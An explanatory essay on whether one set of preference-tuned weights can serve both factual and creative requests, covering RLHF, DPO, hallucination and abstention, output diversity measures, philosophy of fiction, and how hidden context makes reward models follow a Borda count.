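# Can One Set of Trained Preferences Serve Both Factual and Creative Uses?

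## How preference tuning works, and the argument against a single assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained on judgments of which answers people prefer. People ask the same assistant for facts, such as dates and definitions, and for creative work, such as stories, product names and jokes. There is a fairly simple argument that one set of trained preferences cannot serve both kinds of request.

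Suppose a user sends an assistant two requests, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach", twenty times each, in a fresh conversation every time. A good assistant answers "Canberra" all twenty times, though the wording may vary. If one reply in twenty is "Sydney", a user who asks only once has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer and no way of telling. The stories, however, should differ in substance. If the bear befriends a lonely crab and learns to share in all twenty, each story may be good, but the set is poor. Someone who wants options to choose from will notice the repetition, and so will a teacher whose class of thirty has used the same assistant for its homework.

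*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines a creative system as one whose responses are each creative and also differ from one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) separates quality, diversity and novelty, and notes that a model can have one without the others. It can give a good but predictable answer every time, vary only among familiar patterns, or produce something unexpected that makes no sense. High quality without diversity is right for the Canberra example but a failing in the bear stories.

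### From base model to assistant

Developers start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, including a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

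Post-training, meaning all the training after the base model, accounts for that difference. The classic recipe has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of it and describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Preference tuning begins with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to requests, and the model learned to predict those replies the same way it had learned to predict web pages. This training teaches the model to answer a request and then stop.

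The next step is to collect preference judgments. For each request, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred answer. Comparisons are useful partly because, as Lambert notes, it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. They also work for the many requests that, unlike asking who the president is, have no correct answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. But when both answers to a factual request are wrong, one of them still wins, because the winner only has to be better than the loser.

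From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same request have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

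If one bear story scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, that a judge will pick the higher-scoring story. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The prediction depends only on the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount to the scores changes none of the predictions, as long as the amount depends only on the request. So the score of "Canberra" and the score of a bear story are not on a common scale, and nobody asked a judge to compare them.

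### Training against the reward model

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to a new batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Together with the collection of judgments, this step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and if training pursues it without restraint the assistant drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the assistant as it stood after the example answers. The full objective is

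$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the assistant in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Training maximizes the average score of the assistant's answers minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model. The distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the answers the assistant now gives. An answer that is now four times as probable as before contributes ln 4, about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this subtracts about 0.14 from the answer's score, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores well enough to offset the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets the assistant move further from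 the reference model to raise its score.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the assistant among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve variety by keeping the assistant from settling on a single high-scoring answer. Whether it does preserve variety is disputed, and depends on the form of the objective's solution.

Their own contribution was a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, which dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. They showed that an assistant which solves the objective above already contains its reward model: up to an amount that depends only on the request, the score of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the assistant makes it than the reference model does. Put that score into the Bradley-Terry formula and the judgments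 can train the assistant directly. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO's loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Because DPO is simple and needs little compute, many developers adopted it, including Meta for Llama 3. It has the same objective as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how people judge answers. An argument about what that objective does to an assistant therefore applies to both methods, at least mathematically.

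Developers have added much to the recipe since 2022. AI models now supply many of the preference judgments. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, without a reward model of human taste. Lambert describes how some developers train several specialist models and then teach a single final model to imitate all of them. Preference tuning, the part of post-training that uses judgments of which of two answers is better, is now one stage among several. Developers still rely heavily on it where no program can check the answer, which includes nearly all creative writing.

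Two controls can still change a model's output after training, without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave, for instance to talk like a pirate. Temperature is a setting applied when the model generates text. Raising it makes the model choose less likely words more often, and lowering it keeps the model to the most likely ones.

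### The argument

The case against a single assistant has four premises.

1. Factual requests call for the same correct answer each time, and creative requests call for varied and unexpected ones.
2. Preference tuning teaches one ranking of answers for all requests.
3. Training against that ranking narrows the model's output everywhere.
4. Inside a model, whatever produces invention also produces factual error.

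If all four hold, one preference-tuned assistant must give up some of one use to serve the other.

The opening premise is close to common sense, and some researchers have used it to test models. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts requests into eight categories by what would count as a real difference between two answers. In some of these categories, answers are expected to be alike. The paper measures functional diversity, the degree to which a user would see several answers as meaningfully different. Two differently worded sentences that both name Canberra as Australia's capital are functionally the same, and two stories about a bear may well be too if only the names differ and the plot is the same. The categories do not split neatly into fact and fiction, since a request can have more than one checkable answer.

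Premise 2 is based on how developers build reward models. Of the requests behind InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% were for open-ended writing, 11.2% were for brainstorming, and 12.4% were questions to answer from general knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model on the whole mixture. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), developers usually merge all feedback into one reward function. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) objects to the assumption behind this practice, that every judgment comes from one underlying scale of value.

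Both papers, however, are about differences between people, while the premise is about differences between requests. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) is more relevant. It accepts that assuming a shared preference may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but questions that assumption for matters like the style of a text.

An obvious reply to premise 2 is that a reward model takes the request as input along with the answer, so a single function could in principle favour plain accuracy for some requests and surprise for others. The argument therefore needs the premise to mean both that there is one function and that the judgments behind it favour much the same qualities whatever the request. The set-up gives the premise some support. Judges compare single answers and the reward model scores them one at a time, so neither the judgments nor the scores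 reflect whether a story repeats earlier ones.

Premise 3 is that training on the ranking narrows the model's output everywhere. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this narrowing from the KL-penalized objective itself, including for DPO. In the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) likewise says these objectives tend to concentrate probability on a small set of preferred responses. Developers want this when the question is the capital of Australia. But if training narrowed the output only where one answer really is better than the rest, the bear stories would stay varied and the argument would fail at this premise.

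Premise 4 is the boldest. A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported. Fiction also consists largely of fluent statements that are false. An invented seaside hotel is fine in a story about a bear, but an assistant that recommends it to a user looking for somewhere to stay has failed. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off between creativity and hallucination is structural, meaning that it lies in how current models represent and generate text and would not go away with better prompts or tests.

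The argument needs premise 4 because the other three show only that the stories get worse. A developer could fix that by tuning more lightly or raising the temperature, if doing so didn't reduce accuracy. Premise 4 is that it does. Even with all four premises, the conclusion is modest because it doesn't specify how much is lost. It would hold for an assistant that gave up one correct answer in ten thousand for much better stories, and few people would object to that trade, so the size of the effects matters as much as whether they exist.

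Developers and researchers have proposed three ways to serve both factual and creative uses. The first is to keep a single model and use the system prompt to ask for accuracy or invention as needed. The second is to tune separate variants, each with its own weights or with weights added to a shared model, and send each request to the variant that suits it. The third is to train the model with a conditional reward model, which takes the standard to apply as an input and scores answers by it.

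## What factual reliability and creative exploration require

Premise 1 contrasts reliable answers to factual requests with creative answers to other requests. But "reliable" and "creative" each cover several properties, and an assistant can have some of them without the others. Only some of the properties that make an assistant reliable conflict with those that make it creative.

### What makes an assistant reliable

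The most basic property is correctness, or whether the answer matches the facts. Developers usually report it as accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this figure can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, so it would be the better choice for anyone who had to act on the answers.

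Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention. According to *I-CALM* (2026), researchers now treat it as a capability of its own, with its own benchmarks. How often an assistant should abstain depends on what an error costs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the assistant's answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - (1-p)L$ points on average, which is more than zero only if

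$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks take no points off for wrong answers, so a model scores better by guessing than by not answering. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and with a 9-point penalty, only when it is more than 90% sure. The right penalty depends on the question, because making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator.

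An assistant can follow such a rule only if it can judge how likely it is to be right. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that three in four of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the scoring rule. Under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to refuse every question. Calibration doesn't guarantee knowledge, though, since a model that is 50% sure of every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

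The remaining property is consistency, which means giving the same answer in substance each time. Inconsistency is a warning sign because conflicting answers can't all be right. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* includes two replies to the question of which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award. One names Apache Hadoop and the other the Eclipse project, so at most one is correct. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that systematic errors can escape detection methods that look for disagreement between answers.

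### What makes answers varied

A creative answer has to be good, and it should also be new. Novelty is different from variety, though the two are easy to confuse. A story is novel if it differs from what readers already know, and a set of stories is varied if the stories differ from each other. An assistant could achieve novelty without variety by inventing an original plot and then telling it twenty times.

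Variety can occur within one answer or across several. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that current models tend to pack several perspectives into one reply, which reduces variation between replies. For a user naming a café, a list of ten different names may be enough variety. But if ten café owners in the same town ask and all receive the same list, the variety within it doesn't help them much.

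Then there is the question of how much two answers must differ before the difference counts. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as functionally different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They then combine variety with quality in one score. They imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability $p$, which they set at 0.8. For $k$ answers, the score is

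$$\frac{n_1 q_1 + p\, n_2 q_2 + p^2 n_3 q_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k q_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}},$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs functionally from all earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't. Ten bear stories of quality 8 with ten different plots score 8. If all ten share a plot, only the first counts and the score falls to about 1.8. Ten different but dreadful stories of quality 1 score 1. With $p$ at zero the user never asks again, and the formula gives the quality of a single answer, which is what most benchmarks measure.

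Despite its name, the benchmark does not check whether an answer is original, so ten stock plots would not lose points for being familiar. Judging whether two answers differ functionally is also hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled themselves, and it matched human labels on 79 of 100 further pairs.

### Eight kinds of request

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* defines functional diversity separately for each of its eight kinds of request, because the differences that matter depend on the task. A plot twist is a meaningful difference between two stories, for example, but is irrelevant to solutions to an equation. The examples below and the descriptions of what may vary come from the paper. The descriptions of what should stay fixed are partly inferred from its definitions and the checklists it uses to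 grade answers.

| Kind of request | Example | What should stay fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Only the wording |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The country must be Spanish-speaking | Which country |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | A whole number from 1 to 6 | Which number |
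| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The answer, 9 | The method |
| Open problem or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy use. | The two requirements | The design |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Agreement with credible references | The perspective on the facts |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | The form, including an answer that fits | Theme, tone, structure |
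| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Suitability for the occasion | The view or suggestion |

Every row has something fixed, and only the top row leaves nothing but the wording free.

The researchers ran a small user study to see whether people notice the differences that the taxonomy describes. Two groups of 11 professional annotators labelled the same 105 pairs of answers, all from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as "same" or "different". The study left out one of the eight categories, which covers problems like the one about 196, because several annotators lacked the mathematics to judge the solutions. One group used its own sense of what a user would find meaningfully different, while the other saw the taxonomy's definition for each kind of request. The two groups' majority votes had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

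The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the majority vote of the unguided group. Counting shared words gave a correlation of 0.63. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, gave 0.78, and the *NoveltyBench* classifier gave 0.60. Language models that judged each pair by the taxonomy's definition did best, at 0.90 to 0.94. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures: 0.67 for words, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.93 for the guided models.)

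The support is uneven, though. For requests with one or many correct answers, the guided models matched the human majority perfectly, but there were only 15 pairs of each kind, and it is easy to see whether two replies name the same country. For creative writing, the correlations ran from 0.67 to 0.87, and the unguided annotators agreed with each other only 74% of the time. The annotators also judged only whether two answers differed, not whether the difference was welcome. It is plausible that answers should vary when a user asks for a riddle but not when a user asks for a capital, but that claim still rests on the researchers' judgment.

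One set of results in the paper is hard to reconcile with a single scale running from consistent to varied. The researchers drew five answers to each request at temperature 1 and counted how many were functionally different. GPT-4o varied too much on questions with one correct answer, averaging 2.11 different answers, and too little on creative requests, averaging 1.40. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 2.55 and 1.87, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet varied slightly more on creative requests (1.47) than on single-answer questions (1.28). Nearly all the single-answer questions came from SimpleQA, whose creators picked questions that leading models found hard, so easier questions would probably produce less variation.

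Dhingra makes the general point in a framework of four contexts, where the value of variation in a model's output depends on the aim of the task. Variation counts as error when the aim is factual correctness, but as creativity when the aim is usefulness to the user, as in brainstorming. When the aim is fair representation, sameness is the failure, for instance when a model makes every unspecified character a member of the majority population. Sameness is desirable when the aim is safety, because a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user words it.

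A single request can involve several of these aims. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the reply should offer a range of treatments. Dhingra acknowledges that the framework shows where aims conflict but not how to resolve the conflict. The framework also conflates error with variation. Dhingra treats variation as the main failure in the factual context, but a model can also fail by repeating the same misconception in every reply.

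### Asserting and inventing

A sentence in a story can be word for word the same as a false statement of fact. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) tries to explain why the story's author has still not said anything false. He compares a newspaper report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a Second Lieutenant Chase-White potters about a Dublin garden in April 1916. Shanahan is making assertions, so she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, must be able to give evidence for it, and must believe it. If the officials in her report never met, she is mistaken or lying.

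Murdoch has none of these obligations. In Searle's account, she pretends to make assertions, without intending to deceive, under conventions that suspend the usual rules. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but she is not committed to their truth, so she has not made a mistake if no Chase-White ever existed.

Searle adds that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that nothing in the wording marks it as such. This is difficult to apply to AI assistants because people disagree about whether a language model has intentions. The user's request can probably take the place of that intention. Someone who asks for a story about a bear invokes the conventions of fiction, unlike someone who asks where to stay. The philosopher García-Carpintero argues that making fiction is a distinct kind of speech act rather than pretence. On either view, the invented seaside hotel is a false assertion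 in travel advice but not in the bear story.

Abstention and calibration, too, apply to assertions. An assistant that declined to name the bear for lack of evidence would have misunderstood the request.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, reach a related conclusion from the study of conversation. They doubt that any single standard could suit everything an assistant says. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as cooperation under tacit rules, or maxims. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that what this maxim requires depends on the purpose of the conversation. Scientific discourse aims at knowledge, so claims should fit the evidence and speakers should not present opinion as fact. Creative exchange aims at original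 work and self-expression. Its norms include the freedom to surprise, and it need not matter much whether a sentence is true.

*Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) seems to conflict with this position, since it proposes the same maxims for human and AI speakers, including truthfulness and honesty. But the two positions are compatible if a story's invented sentences are not assertions, because an assistant could then follow a rule against asserting falsehoods everywhere and still write fiction. A rule of truthfulness doesn't cover originality, though, which is needed when writing a story but not when giving a date.

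### Hard cases

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that many real conversations cross the boundaries between their domains. A request for a historical novel is one example. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. In *War and Peace*, Pierre and Natasha are invented, but Russia and Napoleon are real. Conan Doyle could invent Sherlock Holmes freely, but sending him from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route would have been a mistake. So if a user asks twenty times for the opening of a novel about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow, the characters and scenes should differ while the year stays 1812. How many facts are binding depends on the genre, so a fantasy in which Napoleon has dragons may change the date as well.

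An analogy in a science lesson counts as an assertion, even though it looks like invention. Searle distinguishes figurative speech from fiction because a speaker can use a metaphor to make a serious claim. A teacher who compares electric current to water in a pipe is telling the class something about current. An assistant could offer several different comparisons, as long as each conveys the same physics. The water comparison breaks down in places. Water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting the only wire in a circuit stops the current. An assistant that let a pupil conclude that electricity leaks from the cut end would have caused a factual error with a creative device. Some looseness is fine, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept simplifications in a school textbook that would be out of place in a journal article.

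Research hypotheses are harder. Someone who asks for ten possible reasons why a bee population is shrinking wants ten different ideas, and most of them will probably be wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that informal talk between scientists may appropriately focus on untested hunches. But a hypothesis is a suggestion about the real world, so the facts behind it, such as when the decline began, have to be right. Calibration also matters, because a hunch that the assistant presents as a finding is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. Labelling ideas as hunches doesn't remove the tradeoff between novelty and likely truth. An unusual hypothesis is often less likely to be true than a familiar one, so a user who asks for surprising ideas usually has to accept a lower chance that any of them is correct.

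Reliability requires consistent answers only when a question has one correct answer. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" is a factual request, but an assistant can correctly say Peru one time and Spain the next. Zhang and colleagues include a similar request, "List a capital city in Africa", in their set of prompts that should produce varied answers. The variety matters mainly to people who ask repeatedly or compare answers, because a user who asks only once loses nothing if the assistant always says Mexico.

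It is not always easy to tell whether a question has only one correct answer. The taxonomy's example of such a question, "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", has two, since Mexico is the largest by population and Argentina by area. Dhingra gives the similar example of who was president of the United States in 2025. Joe Biden was president until January 20, and Donald Trump was afterwards. The most reliable reply to a question like this gives both answers every time, so there is variety within each reply but none across replies.

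The two aims contradict each other only for the same request at the same level of description. An assistant cannot always name the same capital of Australia and also vary its answer, and it cannot give twenty bear stories both the same plot and different plots. But it can vary how it counts the divisors of 196 and still answer 9, and it can vary the characters in a story about the retreat from Moscow and still set it in 1812. Premise 1 is therefore right that different requests need different treatment, and for some the difference is stark. It doesn't show that one assistant cannot serve both aims, because an assistant that could tell from each request what to hold fixed would satisfy both. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* presents a sampling method built on that idea. For the argument to succeed, the other premises must show that preference tuning leaves a model unable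 to make that distinction or act on it.

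## Whether preference tuning teaches one ranking for every request

Premise 2 is that preference tuning teaches one ranking of answers for all requests. This could mean three things, depending on what determines an answer's score. Request-blind scoring depends on the answer alone, so the same answer would get the same score for any request. Request-aware scoring depends on both the request and the answer. Purpose-aware scoring also depends on what the user wants the answer for, which the request may not state.

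If scoring were request-blind, the argument against a single assistant would be nearly won. A ranking that put plain, accurate prose first for the capital of Australia would also put it first for a bear story. Request-aware scoring doesn't have this problem. Suppose $n(y)$ measures how much of an answer $y$ is invented. Then

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -n(y) & \text{if the request } x \text{ asks for facts} \\ \phantom{-}n(y) & \text{if } x \text{ asks for fiction} \end{cases}$$

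is one function, yet it penalizes invention in one case and rewards it in the other. Bradley-Terry training can produce such a function, because judges only ever compare two answers to the same request. Purpose-aware scoring can go further and apply opposite standards to two users who type identical words.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a milder example. A good summary is more concise than a good piece of creative writing, so a cut that improves a summary can spoil a creative piece. They add that the type of request has to change how a quality counts, since a flat bonus for every answer to a creative request would cancel out when two answers to the same request are compared.

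### Whether reward models use the request

A reward model receives the request along with the answer, but training doesn't force it to use the request much. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a preference dataset rarely contains the same pair of answers under two different requests, so a model can reduce its training error just by learning which answers look good in general. They tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs of answers from its own training data, replacing each request with others from the same dataset. The gap between the two answers' scores stayed centred on its original value, even though the new requests would usually have been unrelated to either answer.

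This is weaker evidence for request-blind scoring than it seems, because an answer usually reveals something about its request. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that adding the request to a numerical representation of the answers did not improve predictions of which answer people preferred. They suggest that the answers often imply the request, as when one mentions a trip to Rome on a budget of 1,000 dollars. Scoring based on the answer alone could therefore still apply different standards to stories and encyclopedia-like paragraphs. It would go wrong when the form of the answer didn't suit the request, as with the invented hotel in travel advice.

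The judgments must also reflect different standards for a request-aware score to learn them. Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets after removing requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions. Their method finds features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, then estimates how each feature relates to winning, controlling for length. On Reddit, informal language was associated with a 7-point higher win rate. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, a neutral and formal tone was associated with a 9-point higher win rate. In Community Alignment, another dataset about values, recommending off-the-beaten-path options was associated with a 7-point lower win rate.

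The standards differ between groups of judges, but these differences don't show whether the same judges switch standards between facts and fiction. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix datasets, as is common, may be training on contradictory signals. A reward model's input doesn't normally identify which dataset a comparison came from, so the model can only infer this from the text.

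### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that influences a preference judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the criterion the judge applied, or a lapse of attention. The user's purpose is hidden context whenever the request doesn't reveal it. "Tell me about the founding of Rome" could come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent who wants a bedtime story, and the two would choose different answers.

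The reward model still has to give each answer one score, so training must combine the conflicting judgments somehow. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of judgments, across all hidden contexts, in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate against a set $A$ of candidate answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b),$$

where an answer counts as tied with itself, so $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited judgments, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

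The idea of the proof is simple. At the best setting of the scores, no small change to any score reduces the training error. Leaving aside a small technical term that keeps the scores finite, this condition comes to

$$\sum_{b \in A} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b) \qquad \text{for every answer } a.$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts if $a$ meets each candidate once, and the right side is the number $a$ actually wins on average. The left side rises with $r_a$ and is otherwise the same expression for every answer, so an answer with a higher score always has more actual wins. Training matches each answer's total wins, but not necessarily the result of each pairing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats alignment as a voting problem, traces this identity to a 1929 paper on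 tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Another way to combine the judges' preferences is expected utility, the average value of an answer over all hidden contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which expected utility and Borda count disagree. In their example, 60% of judges value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is valued at 3 by 90% of judges and at 1 by the others, and everyone values answer C at 2. The expected utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A also wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for A, so training ranks B first. Comparisons record which answer won but not by how much, so judges can't show that they value A at 10.

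No other training method using only comparisons could fix this in general. Suppose half the judges gain 3 from an answer and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If half instead gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. In both cases the answer wins exactly half its comparisons with an answer worth 0 to everyone, so the data are identical.

The two rules agree when hidden context shifts the value of each answer by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. Careless judging might produce shifts like these, but a difference in purpose doesn't, because it raises the value of a story while lowering the value of a plain account.

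### The founding of Rome

Suppose judges compare four answers to the request about Rome. The accurate answer gives the traditional founding date, 753 BC, and compares it with the archaeological evidence. The imaginative answer tells the legend of Romulus and Remus from the point of view of the she-wolf who nursed them. The mixed answer has a few facts and a short version of the legend, and the weak answer is a vague paragraph about how old and important the city is.

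A share $p$ of the judges have a factual purpose and rank the answers accurate, mixed, weak, imaginative. The rest have a creative purpose and rank them imaginative, mixed, weak, accurate. Each answer meets the three others once:

| Answer | Wins with a factual judge | Wins with a creative judge | Sum of pairwise win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 0 | $3p$ |
| Imaginative | 0 | 3 | $3(1-p)$ |
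| Mixed | 2 | 2 | $2p + 2(1-p) = 2$ |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | $p + (1-p) = 1$ |

If we add half a win to each answer's sum for its tie with itself, then divide by four, we get its Borda count, and the order doesn't change. The mixed answer has the highest sum when $3p$ and $3(1-p)$ are both below 2, which means $p$ is between one third and two thirds. It is no judge's first choice, but it loses only if one group makes up more than two thirds of the judges. At $p = 0.6$, most judges prefer the accurate answer to the mixed one in a direct comparison, but the mixed answer still scores higher, 2 to 1.8.

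The fitted scores also don't match the judgments. With an even split, the condition above gives the mixed answer a score about 0.53 higher than either the accurate or the imaginative answer. The reward model therefore predicts that the mixed answer beats each of them 63% of the time, but the true rate is 50%.

Whether the compromise is a bad outcome depends on how much people value it. Suppose each judge values their first choice at 10 and their last choice at 0. If everyone values the mixed answer at 4, then at $p = 0.6$ the accurate answer has the higher expected utility, 6 against 4. If everyone values the mixed answer at 7, it is the best single answer for users whose purpose is unknown.

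The example also depends on both groups finding the mixed answer acceptable. Factual judges might dislike the legend so much that they rank even the weak answer above the mixed one. The two rankings would then be exact opposites, so all four answers would tie if the groups were the same size. Otherwise, the larger group's favourite would win.

Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count generally rewards broad acceptability over strong support, so an answer that nobody much minds can beat one that some people love and others dislike. They cite a classic criticism that the rule can systematically favour bland options over distinctive ones. This matters particularly for creative requests, because a surprising story is likely to divide its readers. Later training can also turn a small lead in score into a large difference in how often the assistant gives each answer.

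The result can change when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Many developers keep only the majority's preference for each pair of answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the Rome example with $p = 0.6$, the accurate answer beats all three others and ranks first, so the creative judges have no influence on which answer wins.

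The ranking also depends on which candidates are in the pool. If the pool contained four near-copies of the accurate answer instead of one, each copy would have a sum of 3.3 at $p = 0.6$ and the mixed answer would have 3.2, so their order would reverse even though nobody's preferences had changed.

A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this restriction can make a linear reward model rank one answer below another even when every judge prefers the first. The Borda count is therefore a guide to the ranking that training pushes toward when purposes conflict, but an actual reward model may not reach it.

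### An experiment with conflicting criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Judges chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, so the criterion was a hidden context for the third model.

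They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. On ordinary requests, the combined model agreed with the judges about helpfulness 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5%, no better than chance, for the harmlessness model.

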